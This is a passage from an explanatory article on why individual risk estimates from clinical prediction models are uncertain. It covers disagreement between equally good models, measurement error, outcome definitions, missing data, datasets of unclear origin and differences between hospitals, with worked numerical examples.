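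r × ln(r/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

This is zero when p equals r and positive otherwise. Its average over all the women below the median is smallest when p is their average risk, so the model predicts 11% for them.

The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show that the spread of estimates around the best version of a wrong model still shrinks as 1/√n, but that the usual formula for its size can be wrong. For example, a model of waiting times may assume that their standard deviation equals their mean. If the standard deviation is really twice the mean, the usual standard error is half of what it should be. A correction called the sandwich estimator fixes the standard error, but the interval is still around the best version of the wrong model. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, notes that estimates often keep their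 bell-shaped distribution even when the model is badly wrong. Neither a narrow interval nor a bell-shaped distribution is therefore evidence that the model is right.

Models with different predictors can disagree however large the sample, without either being wrong. For example, a group of women might have the same values for all of model A's predictors, and a risk of 20% given those values. Model B uses one more predictor, which splits the group into equal halves with risks of 8% and 32%. These risks average 20%, so both models are perfectly calibrated. The table gives the 95% intervals for their estimates.

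| Women in the group | Model A | Model B, lower half | Model B, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% to 28% | 0.5% to 16% | 19% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 19.2% to 20.8% | 7.2% to 8.8% | 30.7% to 33.3% |

With 100 women the intervals overlap, and one might attribute the difference to chance, but with 10,000 the intervals are far apart. More patients make the disagreement clearer without reducing it, and every woman's two estimates remain 12 points apart.

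Model B is more useful than model A. With a threshold of 10%, model A would refer all 100 women, 80 of them unnecessarily. Model B would refer 50, of whom 34 would have a benign tumour, and would miss four cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary referrals, the total harm is equivalent to 80 unnecessary referrals for A and 70 for B. But another predictor could split B's 8% and 32% groups again and change the risk estimates, which is the reference class problem.

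Often neither model contains the other's predictors. The toy models based on age and on CA125, for example, were equally good but disagreed about half the women. Computer scientists use the term predictive multiplicity when several models perform about equally well overall but give the same person different predictions. They call the set of equally good models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the observation to statisticians writing in 1989.

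### How far models disagree about real patients

Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues (2005), in *Equally valid models gave divergent predictions for mortality in acute myocardial infarction*, compared five logistic regressions that estimate the risk of dying soon after a heart attack. Three came from earlier studies, and the researchers built the other two on the GUSTO-I data. They applied all five to the 40,830 GUSTO-I patients, sorted the estimates into risk categories and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was below 0.6 for most pairs of models.

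The three older models predicted risks that were too high on average, and correcting only the constant term in each fixed this. Their AUROCs were 0.76 to 0.78. Re-estimating all their coefficients on GUSTO-I raised the AUROCs only to 0.78 or 0.79, while the two more detailed models reached about 0.82. The remaining gap therefore came mostly from what the models contained, which more patients would not change.

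Pate and colleagues, in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, took this further with the records of 3.86 million people in English general practices who had no history of cardiovascular disease. They built a series of models of ten-year risk, each adding something to the one before, and tested them on 200,000 people held out of the training data. The table shows the predicted risks under the later models for women whose risk was 9% to 10% under model A. Each range covers the middle 95% of these women.

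| Model | What it adds | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | Predictors of QRISK2, the version in use at the time | 9% to 10% |
| B | Extra predictors of QRISK3, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 8.0% to 13.5% |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, thickened heart muscle, many medical records or prescriptions | 7.7% to 16.1% |
| D | Calendar year | 4.9% to 15.0% |
| E | Region of England | 4.6% to 15.5% |
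| F | Better estimates of missing measurements | 4.4% to 16.3% |

The ordinary 95% confidence interval for these women under model A ran on average from 9.1% to 9.9%. With millions of patients, little estimation uncertainty remained, but the range under model F was about 15 times as wide as that interval. The usual performance measure, Harrell's C (a version of the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time), rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

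The largest contribution came from the calendar year. Cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year, or about a third less common over ten years. A model that ignores this trend overestimates the risk of recent patients. Pate and colleagues applied models A and F to people registered with a practice at the start of 2016. Of those at or above the 10% threshold for statins under model A, 57% fell below it under model F, which would correspond to 3.8 million people in England. The trend was even steeper among people taking statins, so growing use of statins did not seem to explain it, but the researchers wanted to examine further whether it partly reflects changes in how practices use the database.

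An outdated average is a mistake that developers can correct, and region and missing measurements belong under applicability uncertainty. The step from A to C gives the clearest evidence of how the choice of predictors affects estimated risk. Women with a risk of 9% to 10% under A had risks from 7.7% to 16.1% under C, much as the extra predictor in the earlier example split a risk of 20% into 8% and 32%.

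*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 techniques on 3.66 million people from the same source. The techniques were 12 kinds of machine learning model, six statistical models that take account of time, and a logistic regression, and all but one used the QRISK3 predictors. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with C statistics of about 0.87. Patients with a risk of 9.5% to 10.5% on QRISK3 had predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2% from a random forest, 2.4% to 7.2% from a neural network and 2.2% to 5.8% from a logistic model. Of the 223,815 patients above a threshold of 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would have fallen below it with another model. Of the 691,664 at or below the threshold, 13.6% would have moved above it.

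These studies are large, but they cover only English patients and one disease. Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, trained six kinds of model on 5,909 women with ovarian tumours and tested them on 3,199 women recruited later. Every model used the same nine predictors. Five of the models, including two kinds of regression, had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.92 for telling benign from malignant tumours. The sixth, a support vector machine, reached 0.89. This method finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of patients, then converts each patient's position relative to that boundary into a probability.

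For 29% of the women, the highest and lowest of the six models' probabilities of a benign tumour differed by at least 20 percentage points, and for 16% they differed by at least 30. The researchers then trained all six models without CA125, which many hospitals don't measure routinely, and the share of women with a difference of at least 20 points rose to 31%. The share of women whom two models placed on opposite sides of the 10% threshold depended heavily on the pair. It was 3% for the neural network and XGBoost with CA125, and 30% for the neural network and the support vector machine without it.

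The most recent comparison, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026), used data on 6,087 people with a suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg. The clot was present in 1,146 of them. By the standard calculation, only 266 patients were needed. The researchers trained five kinds of model on the same six predictors, five of which were yes-or-no questions. Plain logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients) and a neural network all had an AUROC of 0.84, the support vector machine had 0.82 and the random forest 0.81. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers tested the models on the same patients they used to train them.

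One patient's estimated risk of a clot was 1.1% from logistic regression, 1.2% from the neural network, 2.8% from ridge regression, 10% from the support vector machine and zero from the random forest. The usual threshold for ruling out a clot is 2%, so the choice of model would determine whether doctors ruled one out. Another patient's estimated risk was 36% from logistic regression, 37% from the neural network and 3% from the random forest. These estimates differ much more, but the decision would be the same because they are all above 2%.

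Across all patients, ridge regression estimated every risk to be above the 2% threshold, so it would have ruled out nobody. Logistic regression would have ruled out 31% of the people without a clot and missed about 2% of the clots. The neural network would have ruled out 75% of the people without a clot and missed 18% of the clots. About 5% of the people it ruled out had a clot, but the figure would be below 2% if the network were well calibrated at low risks. Either the network underestimates risks near the threshold, although its calibration plot looked good overall, or the published classification figures contain an error.

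### Does the spread measure uncertainty?

These ranges depend on which models researchers included, and some of the models in these studies were known to be wrong. A range of 2% to 10% for someone with 10% on QRISK3 therefore does not measure the uncertainty of that patient's risk.

The logistic model and the commonly used machine learning models in Li and colleagues' study ignored loss to follow-up. Many people change their doctor within ten years, and nobody knows whether they later have a heart attack. Only about 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients remained after the researchers removed those who left early. Models that assume patients who leave have no later events underestimate the risk. Suppose a group has a ten-year risk of 10%, with a constant event rate, and half the group moves away after five years. About 5% of those who leave will have had an event by then, so a model that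 counts the rest as event-free estimates the overall risk at about 7.6%. Adding a million patients with the same pattern of leaving would not correct this underestimate.

The calibration plots showed that the models ignoring loss to follow-up gave risks that were too low. The ranges for the random forest, the neural network and the logistic model also lie entirely below 9.5%, where the QRISK3 group begins, whereas models that differed only in detail would scatter on both sides of it. Much of the 57.8% reclassification is therefore known error that a careful developer would have removed, and gives no reason to doubt QRISK3. But this error does not explain all of it, because when the researchers repeated the comparison without the patients who had left early, the risks changed in size but varied as much between models as before. They had also trained each kind of machine learning model on 100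 samples, so some of the spread is estimation uncertainty.

The same caution applies to the other two comparisons of methods. In the ovarian data, the support vector machine was by far the worst calibrated of the six models, and one bad model can widen the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. In the thrombosis data, the forest overestimated and the support vector machine underestimated parts of the risk range. The better calibrated models disagreed much less, though 1.1% and 2.8% are still on opposite sides of 2%. Yusufujiang and colleagues accept that differences in calibration explain part of the variation and attribute the rest to the choice of method.

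Studies outside clinical risk prediction also suggest that equally good models need not disagree badly. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, calculated the minimum possible agreement among equally accurate models and found that real models for predicting reoffending agreed substantially more. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of 20 medical image classifiers, varying only the random start. Copies of a blood cell classifier gave conflicting diagnoses for 1.2% of images, the lowest rate, and copies of a breast ultrasound classifier did so for 50%, the highest. Disagreement was greatest on difficult images and in less accurate classifiers.

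The spread across a set of models can also be smaller than the error. In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, all 50 copies sometimes agreed on the same wrong diagnosis. If Li and colleagues had included only models that ignore loss to follow-up, the estimates would have been closer together and nearly all too low. The spread shows how much the estimate depends on the choices the researchers varied, but it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the error in a patient's risk. It is most informative when every model in the set is one that a competent developer might have published. The step from model A to model C in the study by Pate and colleagues comes closest to that.

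### The same data in different hands

Barreñada and colleagues treat the researcher who makes these choices as a source of uncertainty that affects all the others. Researchers differ in their knowledge of the disease, statistical training and preferences. Reviews of published models also find many practices that methodologists discourage, such as splitting predictors into two categories, excluding patients with incomplete records and leaving software settings at their defaults.

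In the best-known illustration, 29 teams with 61 analysts received the same football data and were asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Steyerberg reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.3. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2.93 means that the odds of a red card are almost three times as high for dark-skinned players. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. Together, the teams used 21 different combinations of other variables.

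Sampling did not cause these differences, because all the teams had the same sample. Suppose a predictor in a clinical model had these odds ratios, and a patient without it had a risk of 10%. With the predictor, the patient's risk would be 9% using the lowest estimate, 13% using the median and 25% using the highest. The comparison is limited because the teams were estimating one association, not building a prediction model. In a prediction model, other predictors can make up for a coefficient that is too low, so estimated risks may vary less than coefficients do.

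### Good practice, averaging and reporting many models

The simplest remedy is to avoid choices known to be bad. Barreñada and colleagues recommend better education, literature searches to identify predictors, and pilot studies to compare classes of model. A cautionary example is MMRpredict, which estimates the chance that a patient with bowel cancer carries an inherited fault in DNA repair genes. According to *Clinical prediction models cannot be trusted when common modeling approaches are followed*, its developers had only 38 patients with the outcome and validated it on data with 35 more. Many years later, it came last of three models in a study of 5,755 patients from 11 cohorts.

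Agreement on good practice would remove much of the known error in the studies above, but it would not settle which of several defensible lists of predictors to use. Adopting one list by convention would reduce the spread between published models without bringing the patient's estimate any closer to her conditional risk.

Another remedy is to combine several models. Bayesian model averaging gives each candidate a weight and adds up the weighted estimates:

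combined estimate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Each weight is the probability, given the data, that its candidate is the true model. It is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability the model gave to the observed outcomes. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain that this weighting is right if one of the candidates is true and the priors are correct. If none is true, then as n grows the method puts all its weight on the single candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) makes the same point.

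A small example shows why. Suppose 20% of patients have an outcome, and there are two candidate models. One says the risk is 14%, the other says 26%, and both start with a weight of one half. Every patient with the outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the 26% model by 0.26/0.14, and every patient without it multiplies them by 0.74/0.86. If exactly 20% of patients have the outcome, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

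0.2 × ln(0.26/0.14) + 0.8 × ln(0.74/0.86) = 0.0036 per patient

This is a tiny advantage, but it accumulates with every patient.

| Patients | Weight on the 26% model | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 59% | 21.1% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 25.7% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 26.0% |

The combined estimate starts out exactly right and gets worse as data accumulate. The weights reflect uncertainty about which candidate model is true, and more data removes that uncertainty even when neither is true. A researcher who used the weights to measure model uncertainty would conclude that none remained with 10,000 patients.

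The weights are also sensitive to assumptions that hardly affect the estimates. Yao and colleagues give the example of a coefficient that probably lies between −1 and 1. A prior with a scale of 10 is already almost flat over that range, so raising the scale to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimated coefficient but divides the model's probability by about 10 or 100.

Their alternative, stacking, leaves out one patient at a time, predicts that patient's outcome with each model fitted to the other patients, and chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions. As n grows, these weights approach those of the best possible mixture of the candidates. In the example, they would approach one half each, and the combined prediction would be 20%. In simulations and on real data, the researchers found that stacking did better than Bayesian averaging when the true model was not among the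 candidates.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes the statistician Edward George, who defends Bayesian averaging even in that situation. He argues that a mixture of wrong models can approximate a truth outside all of them, and so improve on any single choice. In the example, this holds for small samples, where the average of 14% and 26% is far better than either. The argument weakens as the weight concentrates on one model. Averaging by either method also gives the patient a single number, which hides how much the models disagree.

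In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel (2026) suggests that developers report an individual conflict ratio, which measures how much equally good models disagree about one person's case. She argues that this could help companies comply with the accuracy rules in the European Union's AI Act. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend combining many classifiers and passing a case to a human expert when the classifiers disagree too much, which made the remaining predictions more accurate and stable. For reoffending, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally good models assigns. The same rule would miss tumours in cancer diagnosis, so the right way to handle disagreement depends on the decision.

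All of this requires building the other models. Like every measure of spread, the conflict ratio is also limited because it depends on which models are in the set, but it can still help identify the patients for whom the choice of model matters. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes a method that finds the kinds of patient on whom two models strongly disagree, then uses data to bring the predictions closer together.

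For example, the toy models based on age and CA125 gave older women with a low CA125 risks of 18% and 8%, which cannot both be right for this subgroup. If researchers counted the outcomes of 1,000 such women, the observed proportion would probably lie within two points of the true 12%, which would rule out both estimates. More patients settle the disagreement here, although retraining the two models on them would not. The check requires data in which hospitals recorded both age and CA125 for every woman and measured CA125 in the same way.

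## Data uncertainty in measurements, definitions and missing values

Counting the outcomes of 1,000 older women with a low CA125 would show which of the two toy models is right only if "low CA125" and "malignant" meant the same thing in every hospital. Data uncertainty comes from differences in definitions and measurements, and from how researchers fill in missing values. If the 58-year-old woman has a borderline tumour, which grows abnormally but doesn't invade the tissue around it, the definition determines whether it counts as malignant. Her sonographer recorded a fifth solid tissue, but another might have recorded a third, which would have raised her estimated risk from 12% to 15%. And if some women in the training sample never had their CA125 measured, researchers have to fill in a value.

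Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*) dispute the view of some machine learning researchers that model uncertainty can be ignored if a method is flexible enough to represent any pattern. They argue that this holds only if every relevant predictor is available and free of measurement error. A neural network that learns the exact relation between readings and outcomes learns it only for readings taken in the same way as those in its training data.

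### When a noisy measurement does harm

Suppose a laboratory can measure a blood marker x exactly. In the target population, x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the log-odds of disease are −2 + x. Researchers learn this formula from laboratory data, but a hospital applies it to readings from a cheaper bedside device, which scatter around the true value. The device has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that real differences between patients account for 80% of the variance in its readings and noise accounts for the rest.

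For a patient with a reading of 2, the formula gives log-odds of 0 and a risk of 50%. But true values near the average are more common than true values far above it, so many readings of 2 are that high partly because noise raised them. The average true value for patients with this reading is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which makes the log-odds about −0.4 and the risk about 40%.

If the researchers had built the model from the device's readings, its log-odds would have been roughly −2 + 0.8 × reading, and it would have estimated this patient's risk at 40%. It would have ranked patients slightly less well than the laboratory model, because noisy readings carry less information, but its estimates would have been well calibrated. The harm comes from training the model on laboratory measurements and then applying it to device readings.

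More laboratory data do not remove the error. For an estimate p from n patients, where r is the right risk for a patient with this reading, the average squared error is

average of (p − r)² = b² + c/n

Here b is the bias, which does not change with the number of patients, and c/n is the variance due to estimation uncertainty. In the example, b is about 0.1 (ten percentage points), and the variance formula for logistic regression gives a c of about 2. The typical error in the table is the square root of the whole expression.

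| Patients in the training sample | Standard error of the estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 4.5 points | 11 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 10.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 10.0 points |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, while the typical error hardly changes after the first thousand patients. Bootstrapping would not reveal the bias either, because every resample would contain only laboratory measurements.

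Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated such mismatches in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They described a practical measurement W of an exact value X as W = ψ + θX + noise, where ψ shifts every reading by the same amount and θ stretches or squeezes the scale. They built logistic models on 2,000 simulated patients and tested them on 2,000 others, repeating this 10,000 times for each of 432 scenarios. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of X, which gives reliabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 when θ = 1. The table shows their results for models with one predictor, with ranges covering values of θ from 0.5 to 2.

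| Measurement in use, compared with training | AUROC in training | AUROC in use | Calibration slope in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Less precise | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| More precise | 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.78 | 2.16 to 3.16 |

A better measurement improved the ranking of patients but made the estimated risks wrong. A calibration slope above 1 means that the estimates were not extreme enough. This would happen in the example if the hospital entered an exact value of 2 into the model built on device readings and got 40% instead of 50%. A constant shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which a glucose monitor from another manufacturer might introduce, left the AUROC unchanged but made the model overestimate risk overall. In the example, such a shift would raise an average patient's estimate from 12% to 15%.

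Some of these simulated devices were very poor, and the effects were smaller when the model had a second predictor whose measurement did not change. Differences in measurement between studies and practice are common, though. Studies often average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy practice may take one. Researchers measure height, while clinics ask the patient. Luijken and colleagues point out that using a model may also change how its predictors are measured. Once doctors know that body weight matters, they may weigh the patients they are worried about and ask the others.

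Statistical methods can recover the relation between an outcome and a predictor's true value from noisy data, but they can make predictions worse if future patients' readings are also noisy. The corrected formula is again −2 + x, so a noisy reading of 2 again gives a prediction of 50%. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) criticises work that trains on noisy data and then predicts for people with error-free values.

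### What counts as a case

Doctors call a blood clot in a vein provoked if something such as surgery or a plaster cast helped bring it on, and unprovoked otherwise. Guidelines generally advise patients with a provoked clot to stop blood thinners after three months and those with an unprovoked clot to continue. The three best-known models for the risk of another clot, Vienna, HERDOO2 and DASH, apply only to people whose first clot was unprovoked. *Systematic review of prognostic models for recurrent venous thromboembolism* reports that the Vienna developers left out women whose clot was related to the contraceptive pill or hormone replacement therapy, whereas the HERDOO2 and DASH developers counted these clots as unprovoked.

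*Prediction of recurrent venous thrombosis in all patients* (Timp, Braekkan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the performance of models predicting recurrence dropped in an earlier validation study when the researchers applied a different definition of "unprovoked". The drop may be due to whether hormone users were counted as unprovoked. Of the 3,750 Dutch patients in the 2019 study, 31% were using hormones at the time of their first clot, and in the model with clinical predictors only, hormone use lowered the predicted rate of recurrence by almost half. A group of "unprovoked" patients that includes hormone users therefore has a lower average risk than one that excludes them.

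The definition of the outcome matters just as much. Timp and colleagues counted 507 certain, unprovoked recurrences. They excluded 93 that happened in high-risk situations such as surgery, and 145 uncertain ones that may have been extensions of the first clot. The two-year risk in the whole group was 7.4%. If the excluded events were spread over time in the same way, adding the 93 would raise the risk to about 9%, and adding all 238 would raise it to about 11%. The threshold for prolonged treatment, 10% over two years, covers provoked and unprovoked recurrences together. Timp and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition may have led to slight underestimates, but argue that it also reduced misclassification. Their model covers both provoked and unprovoked first clots, so doctors do not have to classify the first clot before using it.

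Official definitions of infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in a large vein, differ between countries. *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction* used the Belgian definition to build models on 30,862 episodes in Leuven. That definition covers laboratory-confirmed bloodstream infections that occur while the line is in place or within 48 hours of its removal, and it excludes those that started elsewhere in the body. The US definition also requires the line to have been in place for more than two calendar days. The US manual is updated every year, and *Temporal and anatomic determinants of central-line–associated bloodstream infection risk*, a study of a children's intensive care unit, used the 2020, 2021 and 2022 versions for the events of those years. These definitions are meant for surveillance, and doctors who review a patient's record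 do not always reach the same conclusion. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of National Healthcare Safety Network surveillance definitions to physician review*, compared the two methods for 147 bloodstream infections to find out why they differ.

The period over which researchers count infections also varies. The Leuven models predict infection within seven days. The companion paper on random forests, also titled *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, notes that most earlier models predict infection at any time during the admission. With a constant daily risk of 0.2%, a patient's risk would be 1.4% over seven days and about 6% over a thirty-day stay. Both would be correct, but a doctor who compared them with the same threshold could make opposite decisions.

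Delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in hospital patients, could cause a larger discrepancy. If 30% of a hospital's elderly surgical patients become delirious but doctors record the diagnosis for only a third of them, a model trained on those records will predict an average risk of 10%, and it will look well calibrated in any test that uses the same records. A hospital where nurses test every patient for delirium each day will find three times as many cases as the model predicts. Training on a million more such records would not correct the error, because the recorded rate would still be 10%.

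The effect of definitions is often hard to separate from other differences between datasets. In a Canadian study of ageing, C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, had no clear association with later stroke, while studies using the UK Biobank found a strong one. *Can a blood test predict stroke?* (International Journal of Population Data Science) notes that strokes were identified differently in the two datasets, but the participants also differed in age, and such differences in patient mix can change an association too.

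### Tests that nobody ordered

Hospital records contain only the tests that somebody decided to do. *Testing bias in clinical databases* points out that doctors mostly order laboratory tests for patients in whom they expect an abnormal result, so sick patients have more data on record. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of physical health) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. Researchers who keep only patients with plenty of data will therefore get a sample that is sicker than the hospital's patients as a whole.

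A test order thus carries information about the patient whatever the result, and a model can use this. It then learns how doctors in the training hospital order tests as well as how the disease progresses. In a hospital that runs the same test on everybody, the order carries no information. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that intensive care models may transfer to new patients but not to new measurement practices, and recommends that validation studies examine both. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) analyses the related case where doctors measure an extra predictor only in some patients. A simpler model without that predictor may then fit differently in patients with and without the measurement, because the omitted predictor affects risk in both groups.

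Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which values go missing. They matter because each justifies a different way of filling the gaps.

- Missing completely at random: the gaps have nothing to do with the patients, as when a laboratory loses a batch of samples.
- Missing at random: the gaps depend only on things in the record, as when doctors test older women more often and the record gives everyone's age.
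- Missing not at random: the gaps depend on something outside the record, such as the missing value itself.

Multiple imputation is a common way to handle gaps. It fills in each one several times with different plausible values, based on patients whose values the record does contain, and then pools the results. The standard version relies on the values being missing at random. When they are not, more patients do not help. (Whether this is an error in the data or in the modelling is a matter of definition.)

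Suppose 10,000 women differ only in whether a blood marker is raised or normal. The risk of a malignant tumour is 30% with a raised marker and 5% with a normal one. Doctors test 6,000 women, half of whom have a raised marker. They don't test the other 4,000 because these women look healthy, for reasons nobody records, and only 400 of them have a raised marker. Among the tested women, the marker is raised in 86% of those with a malignant tumour and 42% of those without. The imputation applies these proportions to the untested women and gives about 1,830 of them a raised marker, more than four times the true number. The model then estimates a risk of 24% for a raised marker and 3.7% for a normal one. A million women in the same proportions would give the same two estimates with narrower intervals.

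In this example, dropping the untested women would have given the correct 30% and 5%, because whether a value was missing depended on the marker and not on the outcome. In other data, dropping patients with missing values causes bias, and the records can't show for certain which situation applies. It helps more to know why the values are missing. Timp and colleagues had laboratory markers for only 56% of their patients because the study stopped taking blood samples in June 2002 for logistical reasons. Those reasons had little to do with patients' health, so imputation was easier to defend. The C statistic of their largest model was 0.73 with imputed values and 0.74 in patients with complete data, though it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

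Missing values also reduce the information in a dataset when the assumption behind the imputation is right, and extra patients can make up for that loss. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated models with ten predictors and an outcome in 20% of people, where 10% to 60% of patients lacked at least one value. They increased the sample in steps from the standard minimum, about 900 patients in their settings, to twice that number. At the minimum size, the expected calibration slope often fell below the target of 0.9. Matching a model built on complete data took up to twice as many patients in some of the 240 scenarios, but the necessary increase varied too much for a general rule.

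Martin and colleagues propose a simulation for each new study. The researchers simulate a large population and a training sample, delete values in the pattern they expect, fill the gaps as they plan to, build the model and test it on the population. They repeat this many times and increase the sample until the model performs well enough. If they expect doctors to have incomplete data when using the model, they also need to delete values from the simulated population. The resulting sample size may be wrong if the researchers guess incorrectly why values will be missing.

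### Datasets of unknown origin

All of this assumes that researchers know where their data come from. In July 2026, news outlets reported that many published prediction models used health datasets of unclear origin. The study behind the reports, *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026), examined two datasets on stroke and diabetes from Kaggle, a website where users share data. Neither dataset came with information on when, where, why or how it was collected. The researchers checked them against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, and QUT (2026), the university that led the study, reports a score of 0 out of 9.

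Gibson and colleagues found 125 prediction model studies that used these datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, another 11 had become computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online in July.

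Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the data contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records. Papers that used the stroke data gave their source as clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers or records from the consulting firm McKinsey. One author defended the data by citing 25 other articles that had used them. Kaggle says synthetic data are legitimate for developing and comparing methods but are not primary evidence for medical research. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that journals had retracted seven articles by July, but the stroke dataset was still online at the end of that month.

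Duplicate records also make confidence intervals too narrow. If every patient appears twice, n doubles and the formula gives an interval 29% narrower, although the data contain no new information. An interval calculated from invented records may be narrow, but it is unrelated to any patient's risk.

Two datasets are too few to show how common the problem is, and Gibson's team plans to audit 100 more. Heavy reuse of a few public datasets also occurs in kidney disease research, where *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that 60 of 169 AI studies used the same set of 400 cases. All 60 detected or classified existing disease rather than predicting future disease.

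### Better data or more data

The formula b² + c/n also shows when a small dataset is better than a large one. Suppose the hospital with the bedside device uses it to collect data on 500 of its own patients. For a patient with a reading of 2, a model built on these data has a typical error of about 5.5 points, all from estimation uncertainty, compared with ten points for the model built on a million laboratory measurements. If the hospital added 100,000 laboratory patients to its own 500 and treated all the measurements as equivalent, the error would rise to almost ten points.

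The large dataset is better for some patients. For someone with an average reading of 0, the mismatch causes an error of less than one point, while the model fitted to 500 patients has a typical error of 1.6 points. Bias from a noisy device is greatest for patients with unusual readings, who are often the ones whose treatment is in question.

Poor records can also distort simple averages. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared pneumonia data from electronic records with a gold standard. The simple approach came close overall, but errors in a minority of cases shifted the estimated mortality substantially. Narrowing the patient group improved the result, though the researchers warned that a much narrower group could have its own biases that would be difficult to estimate.

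Some kinds of extra data do reduce the bias, such as repeated measurements of the same patient. If the hospital averages four readings from its device, the reliability rises from 0.8 to 0.94. A patient whose average is 2 then has a risk of about 47%, so the laboratory formula's 50% is about three points too high. Averaging helps because it brings the hospital's measurement closer to the one in the training data. It would do harm if the researchers had built the model on single device readings.

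Shared definitions reduce the differences between models and make their estimates comparable. The review of blood clot models recommends a standard definition of "unprovoked" that excludes patients with temporary or removable risk factors. However, patients benefit from a shared definition only if it describes an outcome that matters to them.

Researchers can also take both a laboratory test and a device reading from a small group of patients, such as 200 people. They can then estimate how the two are related and convert each device reading before they use the formula. For a reading of 2, the uncertainty in this conversion gives a 95% interval from about 37% to 43%, around the correct value of 40%. The conversion removes most of the error, which data from a million more laboratory patients would not reduce. Researchers can also estimate the effect of a new measurement procedure before a hospital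 starts to use a model, but only if they know how the hospital will take its measurements. This is the purpose of *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*.

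## Population uncertainty across hospitals, countries and years

Even if the hospital with the bedside device converts every reading correctly and defines a malignant tumour exactly as the Leuven researchers do, the 58-year-old woman's 12% estimate could be wrong there, because the hospital may see different patients and treat them differently. Population uncertainty comes from such differences between places or over time. Barreñada and colleagues varied the place by training models on patients from Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

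### What differs between hospitals

Populations differ most visibly in how often the outcome occurs. One study tested ovarian tumour models on patients from 17 hospitals in seven countries. At the specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other hospitals. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) uses this study to show how much the mix of patients also varies. Across the nine largest hospitals, the average age ranged from 43 to 56 years and the median tumour diameter from 49 to 70 mm.

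A model's estimates can be wrong in a new hospital if its patients differ in characteristics that the model leaves out. Differences in characteristics that the model includes need not cause errors. If a hospital has more older women, and the model includes age with the right coefficient, its average estimate rises along with the hospital's cancer rate. In the earlier example, one in ten women with the patient's six values carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and the risk for the whole group was 12%. In a hospital with a family cancer clinic, three in ten such women might carry the fault. With the same risks of 48% for carriers and 8% for non-carriers, the group's risk would then be 0.3 × 48% + 0.7 × 8% = 20%. Collecting more patients from Leuven would not reveal this difference.

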